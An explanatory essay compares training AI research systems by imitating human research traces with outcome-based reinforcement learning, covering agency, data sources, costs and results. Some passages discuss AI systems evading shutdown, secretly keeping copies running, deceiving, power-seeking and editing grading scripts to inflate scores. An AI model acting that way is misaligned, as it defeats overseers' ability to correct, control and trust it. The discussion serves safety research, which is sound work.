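# Training AI to do research by imitating human researchers, and whether this yields less goal-directed systems

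## What it means to learn research by copying researchers

AI systems now do a growing share of scientific research, including proposing experiments, writing and running code, and interpreting results. Most are built on large language models, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers can train such a model for research by having it attempt research tasks and rewarding successful attempts. They can also train it to copy what human researchers did, using records of their work. Some writers on AI safety prefer copying because they expect it to produce a system with weaker goals of its own.

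### Copying and rewarding

Imitation learning means training a system, the imitator, to act as a demonstrator would, with no reward for results. The demonstrator is the person or system whose recorded actions serve as examples. In the formal version in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), the learner receives recorded situations together with the action the "expert" took in each, and never observes a reward. The expert is whoever supplied the data and need not act optimally.

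Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to do this. It uses ordinary supervised learning to train a model to predict the demonstrator's next action from what came before. In *How common is imitation?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) pointed out that object recognition systems already copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators, though few people describe them that way.

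Language models already learn by imitation. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller set of chosen examples. According to *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), the two stages share one training rule and differ mainly in the data and in when developers apply it. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes fine-tuning on expert demonstrations as behaviour cloning. Developers can therefore use existing algorithms to clone researchers, but they need research traces, which are time-ordered records of the steps and decisions in a project, including those the researchers later dropped.

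Outcome-based reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they were part of an attempt that scored well. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the versions used for language models to three steps. The model generates several responses to each prompt, an outside source labels each response good or bad, and the model is fine-tuned on the labelled responses. The outside source can be a person or a program, such as a set of tests that code must pass.

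The method also works on tasks that take many steps. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports that a model with 14 billion parameters reached the top of the leaderboard for AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, after training on a pool of just 90 tasks with rewards only for the final outcome. Copying therefore has to compete with a method that already works, at least where a program can check the result.

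### The two objectives

For a single research trace, the cloning loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here *t* numbers the steps of the trace, and *T* is the last one. The researcher's action at step *t* is *a*ₜ, and *h*ₜ is the history before it, which consists of the task, the earlier actions and their results. The policy π is the model treated as a rule that gives every possible next action a probability, and θ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the minus sign makes the loss large when the model gave low probability to what the researcher did. Training adjusts θ to make the total loss over all the traces small.

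For outcome-based reinforcement learning the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\, R(\tau)$$

where τ is a whole attempt from start to finish, *R*(τ) is its reward (often 1 for success and 0 for failure), and 𝔼 is the average over attempts that the model itself produces. The usual way to increase *J* is to follow its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises it fastest:

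$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big( R(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \Big)$$

The same log probabilities appear in the objectives of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that supervised fine-tuning is a policy gradient in which the actions come from a fixed dataset and each has a weight of 1. So the methods differ in who produced the actions and in whether an attempt's result affects how strongly training reinforces them.

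Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, applied the cloning loss to real research. They reconstructed sequences of decisions from the code histories of machine-learning projects and trained a model to predict each decision from the earlier ones. Each decision is labeled by whether the project kept, replaced or abandoned it. The loss doesn't use this label, so an abandoned experiment counts as much as one the project kept. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, but the reward measured how closely its proposal resembled the human decision, so the target was still imitation.

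### A worked example

Suppose a log shows that a researcher added a new component to a model and its accuracy rose. On the third day, the researcher can run an ablation (remove the component and see whether the gain disappears), test the model on a second dataset, or train for longer. The log shows that the researcher ran the ablation, which confirmed what everyone expected, and the project ended with a minor result. Testing on the second dataset, which nobody did, would have revealed a much larger effect.

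Suppose that before training, the model gives the ablation a probability of 0.3, the second dataset 0.2 and longer training 0.5. A language model computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities, so it is easy to calculate how much each training method raises or lowers each score. For reinforcement learning, suppose the second dataset earns a reward of 1 and the other choices earn 0.

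| Option | Probability before training | Push from cloning | Average push from outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.3 | +0.70 | −0.06 |
| Second dataset | 0.2 | −0.20 | +0.16 |
| Longer training | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

Cloning makes the ablation more likely because the researcher chose it. The model gave the ablation a probability of 0.3, so the loss at this step is −log 0.3, about 1.2, and it falls only as that probability rises. The model can't learn from the log that the second dataset was better, because nobody ran that experiment. Over many logs, the model's probabilities move towards how often researchers make each choice. If six in ten researchers would run the ablation at this point, the loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 0.6.

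Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to try the second dataset, but only because it already tries it sometimes. If the probability of trying it started near zero, almost every attempt would get no reward and the weights would hardly change. Davis and Recht stress that fine-tuning on correct answers makes no progress when neither the model nor the engineer can produce them. The reward also applies to the whole attempt, so if the model ran a pointless ablation on the way to a success, training would reinforce the ablation too.

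The researcher was not necessarily wrong. An ablation guards against a false explanation of a result, and a reward based only on headline accuracy does not measure that benefit. The cloned model learns to take the same precaution and to miss the same opportunity. Filtered imitation, which clones only the traces that ended well by some measure, would discard this log, so the model would learn neither from it.

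### What "weaker agency" would mean

Agency here means the degree to which a system chooses actions for their expected outcomes, over long periods and in many kinds of situations. The term is easy to use vaguely, and several groups have tried to break it into measurable parts. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) emphasizes the complexity of the goals a system can pursue, including goals that require long plans with several levels. Four parts matter most for comparing training methods.

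A system's horizon is how far in the future an outcome can be and still affect what the system does now. A tester can measure it by offering a choice between a small immediate gain and a preparatory step whose benefit comes later, then lengthening the delay until the system stops choosing to prepare.

Persistence is the degree to which a system keeps pursuing a goal after an obstacle or interruption. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) grades it on a scale. A system at the lowest level drops a task immediately, one at the next level continues for two or three steps, and one at a higher level keeps to long-term plans under mild disturbance.

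The range of situations concerns whether the same goal shapes behaviour outside the research. A system may pursue a result persistently in its experiments and still readily hand over the project when its operator asks. If it argues, stalls or secretly keeps a copy running, the goal is also shaping its behaviour outside the research.

The last part is the strength of search over plans, meaning how many plans the system compares and how far the one it chooses can differ from what a person would normally do. One test is to leave open a route to a high score that no honest researcher would take, such as editing the script that grades the experiment, and to count how often the system finds and uses it as its computing budget grows.

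This means little unless research skill is held fixed. Boddy and Joseph criticize standard benchmarks for AI agents for mixing agency with intelligence, and a weak system will look unagentic on nearly any test. The useful claim is therefore that, of two systems equally good at research, the imitator scores lower on some of these parts. It can hardly score zero on all of them. A project that lasts months requires a fairly long horizon and a good deal of persistence, so the two systems seem likelier to differ in range and search.

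### Why rewarding results worries people

A research result comes at the end of a long chain of choices, and rewarding the result reinforces whatever choices made it more likely, including ones that nobody foresaw. More computing power, wider access to data, and not being switched off halfway all help with almost any research aim. Goals like these, which are useful for many different ends, are called instrumental goals, and the thesis that capable agents with very different aims will converge on them is called instrumental convergence. *power seeking agents will likely be developed* applies the thesis to training methods. According to the paper, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning produce a simulator that continues a text without regard to the effects of doing so, while reinforcement learning over long tasks turns models into systems that choose actions for their consequences.

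In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the conclusion that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity.

There is also some direct evidence, but it is mixed. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 test scenarios to versions of an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from successive stages of training. The scenarios test for reasoning about behaviors such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deception. After supervised fine-tuning, 25% of the answers contained such reasoning. The rate rose to 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% in the final model.

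That is real but limited evidence against the view that reward training steadily increases power-seeking. The rewards came from automatic checks of individual answers, which is very different from months of open-ended research, and the scenarios tested what the model wrote, not what it would do. The two AI judges that scored the answers agreed only 55% of the time near the peak, so the peak's exact height is uncertain.

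### "Just Imitate Humans?"

Michael Cohen's 2019 LessWrong post *Just Imitate Humans?* is a clear early statement of the proposal to copy people for the sake of safety. Cohen's starting question was whether imitations of people, running on computers, could police the world well enough to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, not whether they could do research. He thought they might manage this policing because they could run much faster than a human thinks and there could be very many of them.

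The plan for collecting data was to put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them text, images and video, and let them respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes are the actions, and everything in between is an observation. A program learns the group's policy from this data, and once it is accurate enough, the developers freeze it and run it. In the comments, one reader liked the proposal, especially as a way to copy AI safety researchers and have the copies solve the remaining safety problems. The same reader estimated a roughly 40% chance that a naive version would produce an optimiser with its own aims inside the imitator.

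Cohen's answer to that worry contains the core of the case for weaker agency. People do plan and pursue goals, so a good imitation of them will too, but it should come out as a "weak, conservative, lazy, impact-sensitive" optimiser, because humans are like that. (Cohen later worked the safety claim into a full argument with Marcus Hutter: Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, contend that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction.)

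The longest exchange in the thread was with Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety. Dai argued that an accurate copy of a person is much harder to build than a capable AI of any sort. A reinforcement learner needs to model people only as closely as its task requires, whereas an imitator also has to learn human quirks that matter neither for safety nor for the job, so dangerous systems could arrive first. Cohen replied that a system able to take over the world would need a good model of human strategic thinking anyway, which makes the two problems about equally hard. Cohen conceded that reinforcement learning is far easier for narrow tasks such as chess.

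Others doubted that the copies would stay safe in unusual conditions. The commenter shminux observed that people are mostly harmless when they hold little power, and expected a large group of fast imitations to become a clique hostile to actual humans. Cohen sketched a variant that addresses part of this problem. At each step, the program estimates how much it would learn from seeing what the real people do next. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the people choose the action and the program updates its model of them. Otherwise, the program does what it predicts they would do. Humans therefore handle unusual situations, at least as long as the program detects that they are unusual.

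Dai argued that the people being imitated would see only a small part of what the imitation had done, so a perfect imitation would program like someone with amnesia, who can read old notes but can't remember earlier work. Cohen agreed with this description. Dai thought such a worker would program less well than an ordinary person. The same handicap would presumably hurt in research, which depends heavily on what someone learned in earlier weeks.

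The thread kept moving between two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a system trained to copy researchers can do research well enough, which depends on the data, on how errors build up over a long project, and on whether the system can exceed the people in its records. The second is whether it is less of an agent than an equally skilled system trained with rewards, which depends on what it had to learn in order to predict those people. A system that loses track of its project after an afternoon may well be harmless, but it doesn't show that more capable systems trained this way are safe. If one finishes a year-long project, someone still has to find out whether it did so by following the habits in its data or by learning to plan for itself.

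## What research leaves on record and what it leaves out

To train an AI to imitate a researcher, a developer needs to know what the researcher did at every step of a project, and what the researcher knew and was looking at before each step. Most research records contain only part of this. Researchers keep them to publish a result, run a program or repeat a procedure, and they can do all of these without writing down which options they rejected or why.

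### Papers and code histories

Papers are the most plentiful record of research, with millions published each year. A paper gives the question, the final method, the results and the argument connecting them. It usually leaves out the failed versions, and it follows the order of the argument, which may differ from the order of the work. A model trained on papers can learn what a finished project looks like but learns little about what to do when an experiment fails.

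Many projects never become papers. Rosenthal (1979), in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*, described an extreme case in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that produced a false positive by chance, while the other 95%, which found nothing significant, stay in file drawers. Rosenthal did not measure the real proportion, because nobody can tell how many studies went unreported, but did offer a way to calculate how many missing null results would make a body of findings no longer significant overall. Even a mild form of this bias matters for imitation, because a model trained on few examples of failed ideas will probably overestimate how often its own will succeed.

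Code histories show more of the order of events. Programmers save their work in commits, which are dated sets of changes with a short message, so a history can include methods researchers later removed. But the record often starts late. Gong and colleagues got usable traces from only about 4% of some 15,000 machine-learning papers, partly because more than half of the code repositories they found had fewer than five commits before publication. Even in the repositories that passed their filters, 57% of commits contained no research decision.

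Of the extracted decisions, 76% were still in effect at the end of the project. Few researchers would say that three quarters of what they try works out. The figure is probably this high because many people test ideas on their own machines and commit only those that look promising, so the record omits the quickest failures.

The results are often missing too. Gong and colleagues kept the code from computational notebooks but dropped the displayed output, which changes whenever someone reruns the notebook. For log files, they recorded little more than that the file had changed. The trace may therefore show that a researcher replaced one component with another but omit the poor result that prompted the change. The data then contain the action *a*ₜ from the cloning loss without much of the history *h*ₜ. A model trained on such data can learn how often researchers make that change after writing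 similar code, averaged over the missing results.

### Notebooks, meetings and chat

Laboratory notebooks contain procedures, measurements and dates. They cover the bench sciences, where there may be little code, but they are harder to obtain than code. According to *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for governing AI-assisted research, most of the research process used to stay in researchers' heads, notes and private files.

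In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar describes a year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories, following 19 projects. He interviewed the scientists, read their drafts and grant proposals, and recorded their weekly meetings. The meetings gave a more accurate and complete picture of how ideas developed than interviews, notebooks or papers did. The scientists often could not remember the steps that had led to a concept.

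Analogies are a good example of what research records leave out. Dunbar counted 99 of them in 16 meetings, nearly all drawn from elsewhere in biology. Scientists used them to design experiments, fix faulty ones and form hypotheses, but rarely remembered them when interviewed afterwards, and many were never written in a notebook. When the scientists compared their problem with a specific earlier case in the same organism, it was usually an experiment from their own laboratory. Even a complete recording of one project would therefore omit some of the experience behind its decisions.

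Much of the reasoning came after unexpected results. At four meetings of one laboratory, scientists reported six experiments with 70 conditions in total. The results matched their expectations in 22 conditions and contradicted them in 18; the other 30 were exploratory. Other members of the group joined in 176 times over the unexpected findings and 23 times over the expected ones. At a meeting of the HIV laboratory, a postdoctoral researcher drew 11 conclusions from the data, and colleagues limited, expanded, replaced or discarded seven of them. A notebook that records only the next experiment would make a decision by several people look like one person's.

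Earlier experiments by Dunbar and David Klahr suggest another gap in the record. They described discovery as a search through two spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. Some of their participants thought of a possible rule and then tested it, while others ran experiments until they saw a pattern. Both approaches can leave the same entry in a log, so a model trained to imitate that entry may not learn the approach that produced it.

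Chat logs leave out what colleagues say to each other in person. AI assistants such as Granola and Otter record many workplace meetings, a trend that Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes, but these recordings don't show what people do alone. There must now be an enormous quantity of both kinds of record, but they belong to employers and mix research with personal and confidential matters, so very little is available for anyone else to train on.

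### Keystrokes and thinking aloud

Drafts show how an argument changed, and keystroke logs show it in much finer detail. *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to log the edits of ten computer science graduate students as they wrote papers in Overleaf, an online editor, from November 2023 to February 2024. The dataset contains 61,504 writing actions from five papers, each with the text before and after the change. Annotators labelled every action with one of 15 intentions, such as generating an idea, improving clarity or correcting a number.

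Producing text accounted for 57% of the actions, generating ideas for 7% and correcting scientific content for under 1%. Most working sessions mixed at least three intentions. The labels are the annotators' interpretations of the edits, not the writers' own accounts. The log also leaves out any outlining or discussion outside the editor. In four of the five projects, only one of the three or four authors took part, and Le and colleagues suspect that privacy concerns kept others away.

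The researchers then tested whether models could learn from the log. After training on it, BERT's score for predicting a writer's next intention rose from 0.04 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. BERT is a small language model. GPT-5, which had no training on the log, scored 0.41. In another test, a fine-tuned Llama model revised documents 100 times in a row. It alternated between drafting and revising in a more humanlike way, but human judges found its text less fluent and coherent than the original model's.

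People give some of the missing reasons when they think aloud while they work. In *Feeling Wistful* (2026), 16 researchers explored academic literature for about 90 minutes each, sharing their screens and talking through their work. These recordings show what a person is looking at and why they choose the next step more directly than any other record, but they total only about 24 hours. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) used a similar method with 18 people, who solved short reasoning problems. Nobody talks continuously through a two-year project, and having to talk may change how people think. Dunbar preferred meetings partly because scientists already explain themselves there.

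### Records made on purpose

Research by AI agents already comes with the complete logs that human research lacks. *Scientist World* (2026) preserves about 6,400 hours of it, including each agent's steps, revisions, experiments and scores. An average attempt took 5.4 hours and included 25 experiments. Training a model to imitate these logs would copy the agents, along with any goals they have, so the logs can't replace human traces in a proposal that relies on human restraint for safety. The same objection applies to machine-written reconstructions of research, such as the 1,170 in *IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026), which were generated from finished papers and proposals.

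New tools could make the human part of research easier to record. The software that accompanies *TRACE*, intended for social science, logs each instruction, choice, check and acceptance as researchers direct AI agents. Researchers have to tell the agents what to do, so some decisions that once stayed private are now written down. *Reflections on Traceability for Visualization Research* (2026) proposes that researchers collect and annotate material throughout a project, then assemble it into threads that readers can follow from an early observation to the result.

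Trattner (2026) makes a narrower proposal in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, published in *PLOS Biology* on December 3, 2026. Trattner points out that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which of their choices it shaped, and wants researchers to keep a short record during the work so that others can check those choices. The record is meant for scrutiny, not training, and would be too short to cover most of a project. Unlike a paper, though, it would be written at the time of the decision, before anyone knew how the project would end.

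### Recording employees and paying experts

Meta tried a more direct method in April 2026, when it told its US employees that it would install software on their work computers for a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. The software would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a list of work applications and websites (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). Meta wanted examples of how people use computers so that its AI agents could do office tasks.

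Employees asked what would happen to personal information, particularly since the software could observe Gmail. When one asked how to opt out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that there was no way to on a work laptop, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. European privacy law kept the programme out of Europe. That week, Meta also confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

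More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to end the programme (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026). Some employees feared the data would help build systems to replace them. In June, Meta let staff pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reported that the exposed material included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions. Meta halted the programme on June 22. In mid-September it was still suspended but not cancelled, and Meta had not explained how it had used the data or whether it had trained any models on it.

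Screenshots could supply some of what code histories lack, because they show what a person was looking at before acting. But Meta was not trying to teach research. Its internal announcement said that AI models already excelled at research and coding but needed help with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. No AI laboratory has publicly described recording its own researchers to train a model on how they do research. Meta probably came closest, since it first launched the initiative inside its AI unit.

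Companies can also pay people to produce records. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In a cheaper approach, OpenAI reportedly worked through the data company Handshake AI to ask contractors to upload real work from previous jobs, such as presentations and spreadsheets. Like papers, these files show the product but little of the process. A paid demonstration can show more of the process, since the buyer can ask the expert to explain each choice and name the alternatives. But buyers will tend to order short tasks with a clear end, and experts who know that someone is watching may tidy up their false starts.

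People also share less when they understand what the data is for. Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li tested this with 971 online participants, in an experiment summarised by the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Half watched a video explaining that AI systems can learn from records of workers' behaviour, including the participants' own survey answers. The other half watched a similar video that did not mention AI training. Of those who saw the explanation, 41% refused a $10 bonus in exchange for their past survey data, compared with 25% of the others. Those who saw the explanation were also less willing to take part in future surveys at their existing pay.

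The participants were survey takers, not scientists, and old survey answers are worth far less than a career's expertise. The effect could be larger among researchers, who have more to lose, or smaller among those who want their field to advance quickly. Researchers could also hold back without refusing outright. They could discuss an important idea on a walk and type only the conclusion, leaving a record that looks complete but omits the most valuable part.

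### What 10,000 researcher-years would cost

Suppose a funder wanted recordings of 10,000 researcher-years of work, including screens, code, messages, meetings and brief spoken explanations of important choices. Suppose also that employing a researcher costs $200,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, and that recording adds $35,000 a year. The added cost includes $20,000 for the tenth of the researcher's time spent explaining choices, a $10,000 payment for consent, and $5,000 for storage and removing confidential material. All these figures are round guesses.

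On these assumptions, recording research that employers already fund would cost $350 million. A funder who also had to pay for the research would spend $2.35 billion. As a rough comparison, 10,000 people working 230 days each at Mercor's average daily payment per contractor would earn about $306 million in total. Few experienced scientists would do full-time research at that rate, and many of Mercor's contractors may work only a few hours a day.

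The number of projects recorded in full depends on how the funder divides the recording time among people. If 10,000 people each made recordings for one year, hardly any project that took a year or longer would be recorded in full, because nearly every recording would start or stop partway through a project. It would be better to record 2,000 people for five years each. Dunbar's study followed 19 projects among 21 scientists, or about one each. It included projects that had only just begun, and some had made little progress by the end of the year, so two years is a reasonable guess for the length of an average project.

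If each researcher works on one project at a time and recording starts at a random point, the expected number of complete projects is

$$N \times \frac{W - D}{D}$$

where *N* is the number of researchers, *W* is the length of the recording and *D* is the length of a project, both in years. For two-year projects this gives 2,000 × 3/2, or 3,000.

| Length of project | Complete projects | Recording cost per project | Cost per project including the research |
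|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8,000 | $44,000 | $294,000 |
| 2 years | 3,000 | $117,000 | $783,000 |
| 3 years | 1,300 | $263,000 | $1.8 million |

The central estimate is therefore 3,000 complete projects for $350 million, or $2.35 billion if the funder also pays for the research. Waiting to record each person until they start a new project would raise the number of complete projects to 4,000. But if three people share each two-year project, the same recordings cover only about 1,000 projects, and a single member who refuses to take part leaves a gap in the team's record.

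## What training on research traces has achieved

The most direct test of learning research from human records is ResearchTrails, the dataset of decisions from code histories that Gong and colleagues released in October 2026. An AI model extracted the traces by reading about 1.2 billion tokens, mostly code changes, which would cost a few thousand dollars at a few dollars per million tokens.

### From commits to decisions

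Gong and colleagues started with 15,234 papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, from 2022 to 2025. For 5,037 of them, they found a code repository whose front page named the paper. They kept only the 677 repositories that had at least five commits before the paper first appeared online, at least 30 days between the first commit and the paper, and at least two commit messages that mentioned research work. Of these, 599 contained at least five research decisions, the minimum for a trace.

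To extract decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reads each commit history in date order, one batch at a time, along with the paper's title and abstract and the decisions it has already found. It marks each commit as irrelevant, evidence for a known decision, a revision of one, the start of a new one, or a mixture of several. If it can't classify a commit, it keeps it in an open thread until later commits make the classification clear.

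One decision often spans many commits. Suppose a team changes the code for a router (the part of a model that sends each input to a suitable component), updates the training script and plots the results. GPT-5.6 Sol records this as a single decision to study the new router. It skips reformatting and routine bug fixes. A program then checks each code excerpt that GPT-5.6 Sol cites against the repository, and removes any decision that has no matching excerpt.

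This produced 13,271 decisions, of which 51% concern experiments, 39% the method itself, and 9% ablations or the tuning of settings. The median trace has 15 decisions and the longest has 205. Researchers later replaced 12% of the decisions and abandoned about as many.

In one trace, a team wanted to speed up image and text models by merging tokens that carry similar information. Between January and May 2024, the team kept changing its rule for which tokens to merge. It began with a hard cutoff for similarity, tried a smoother function, went back to raw similarity for a while, and settled on weights from a bell curve. In May it reversed the formula for the curve's width, then changed it back.

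### Predicting the next decision

Gong and colleagues had a model read the first few decisions of a project and propose the next. Testing whether a proposal was good would have meant carrying it out, so they measured how closely it resembled what the project's researchers did next. An AI judge scores each proposal from 0 to 4, with up to 2 points for concerning the same part of the project and up to 2 for involving the same kind of action. Exact settings don't count, so if the researchers set the batch size (the number of examples a model trains on at once) to 32 and the model proposes 128, it still gets all 4 points. To check the judge, Gong and colleagues had another model write near misses, which concerned a related part of the project and a related action. These averaged 2.39, while unrelated proposals averaged 0.10.

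In the first experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read traces from some of the projects and wrote general advice, which Gong and colleagues call a skill. Google's lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with its weights unchanged, then used this skill to predict decisions in 134 other projects after seeing only the first one, two or three decisions in each. Its average score was 1.62 with the skill and 1.33 without it. A skill written from finished papers left the score at 1.33.

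When Gong and colleagues shuffled the decisions within each trace before Opus wrote the skill, the score dropped to 1.35. Almost all of the gain therefore depends on the order of the decisions, which papers rarely preserve. This is the best evidence so far that traces contain something useful that papers lack.

It is less clear that the skill would help anyone do better research. Much of it consists of rules for guessing what comes next. For example, it advises predicting that researchers who have data but no way to score their results will define one, and, if no rule fits, predicting more work on whatever the last decision concerned. Gong and colleagues show two cases in which the skill changed how GPT-5.6 Sol answered a researcher's question. With the skill, the model suggested finding out which component was at fault before trying a fix. That looks like better research, but two chosen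 examples can't show how often it happens.

The second experiment trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters. The training set contained the second, third and fourth decisions from each of 125 traces, a total of 375 examples and under 3% of the decisions in the dataset. The first stage was behaviour cloning with the loss given earlier. Gong and colleagues tracked perplexity on projects kept out of training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token, so lower is better. It fell through all five passes over the data, but the judged score stopped improving after the third pass, by which point it had risen from 1.03 to 1.20.

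The two measures probably diverged because perplexity depends on every word of the description, while the judge assesses only the part of the project and the type of action. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the descriptions, so Qwen could keep getting better at predicting that model's wording without getting better at predicting what researchers do.

In the second stage, Qwen proposed eight decisions at each point, the judge scored them, and reinforcement learning made the above-average ones more likely. The score rose to 1.51. Opus 5, which played no part in the training, also scored the results, and the average score it gave rose by almost the same amount, from 1.33 to 1.64. This suggests that Qwen did not merely learn to produce decisions that GPT-5.6 Sol rates highly, which was a risk because GPT-5.6 Sol supplied both the rewards and the first score.

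This stage was still imitation, since it rewarded the model for resembling the researchers. But a cloned model matches how often researchers make each choice, while a model rewarded for similarity does best by proposing the most common choice every time. Gong and colleagues limited this effect with a penalty for moving far from the cloned model. Even so, rare choices would tend to become rarer, including the few that lead to discoveries.

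Even after both stages, the average proposal scored well below a deliberate near miss. A higher score also wouldn't necessarily mean better research, because a model gets full marks for reproducing a decision that the researchers later abandoned and loses marks for proposing something better than what they did.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, deal with the same difficulty by claiming less. They give a model a paper's research goal and the results so far, and ask it to choose between the direction that paper's authors recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. They don't treat the authors' choice as correct, so if a model consistently prefers the other direction, they record a difference in taste, which could be a fault or an improvement.

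### Reasoning written after the fact

ResearchTrails contains decisions but few of the reasons for them. In *COGTRL*, Kumbhar, Mashetty and colleagues (2026) tried to supply reasons. The task they set is to plan a study from a goal and some constraints. For example, the goal might be to develop a self-healing coating for offshore structures, with the constraint that the coating be eco-friendly. They knew of no dataset of scientists' reasoning on such problems, so they gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the goal, constraints and finished method from each of 4,990 papers and had it write reasoning that might have led to each step.

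They then fine-tuned two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, with and without this reasoning. AI agents with web access scored the resulting plans for qualities such as plausibility and feasibility. The test used 50 papers on AI and 50 on materials science.

| Training | Llama, AI | Llama, materials | Qwen, AI | Qwen, materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 38.0 | 42.5 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
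| Copying the steps only | 42.4 | 45.8 | 43.1 | 46.2 |
| Copying, with all the reasoning first | 44.3 | 42.3 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| Copying, with reasoning before each step | 45.8 | 47.4 | 45.1 | 47.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, steps only | 48.5 | 50.4 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, steps and reasoning (CogTRL) | 52.6 | 55.6 | 51.1 | 53.2 |

Reasoning before each step raised the model's score by 1.5 to 3.4 points. When the model did all its reasoning at the start, it scored lower than a model trained on the steps alone in three of the four comparisons. So reasoning can help a model trained by imitation, but the gain is small and depends on when the model reasons.

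Reinforcement learning helped more, even without reasoning. It rewarded quality as judged by another OpenAI model, so CogTRL's success is not evidence for imitation. The annotators, four graduate students in chemistry and computer science, preferred CogTRL's plans in 71% of comparisons, but nobody carried out the plans.

The fine-tuning also made the models much worse at other tasks. After training on the steps and reasoning, Llama's average on six general tests fell from 21.1 to 10.4, and Qwen's fell from 32.0 to 22.5. Llama's score on HumanEval, a coding test, fell from 40.2 to 6.3. For a research assistant, planning slightly better doesn't make up for losing most of the ability to write code. After CogTRL's reinforcement learning, Llama's average was 21.4 and Qwen's was 33.3, both a little higher than before the fine-tuning.

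### Why models learn badly from human reasoning

Kumbhar and colleagues use reasoning reconstructed by GPT-4o and leave reasoning written by experts to future work. In mathematics, where several groups have compared human and model-generated reasoning as training material, human reasoning has mostly turned out worse.

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked former competition mathematicians to write out their thinking on 50 problems in great detail. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, on these solutions. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on solutions of similar length to the same problems, written by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They tested the models on 256 competition problems.

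| Source of the training solutions | Number | Correct on one attempt | Correct by majority vote of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Volunteers, first version | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Volunteers, fourth version | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Fourth version, edited by a model | 50 | 7.8–10.0% | 15.6–18.0% |
| A model without long reasoning | 2,499–4,953 | 11.5–12.3% | 14.5–14.8% |

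The volunteers revised their solutions three times, but none of the revisions helped. They first added headings to mark dead ends and fresh attempts, then began by working through simple special cases. For the fourth version, they rearranged the steps into the order in which someone might discover them. People usually solve a problem informally and write the solution afterwards, so they tend to put a conclusion before the steps that led to it.

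Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' styles varied too much for a model to find a pattern in 50 examples. Thousands of solutions written by an ordinary model also produced far less improvement than 50 by QwQ. Training on QwQ's solutions worked about as well when their final answers were wrong (21.2% on one attempt), and almost as well without phrases such as "but wait" (18.7%). The gain seems to come from the structure of the search, including how the model tries things and checks them.

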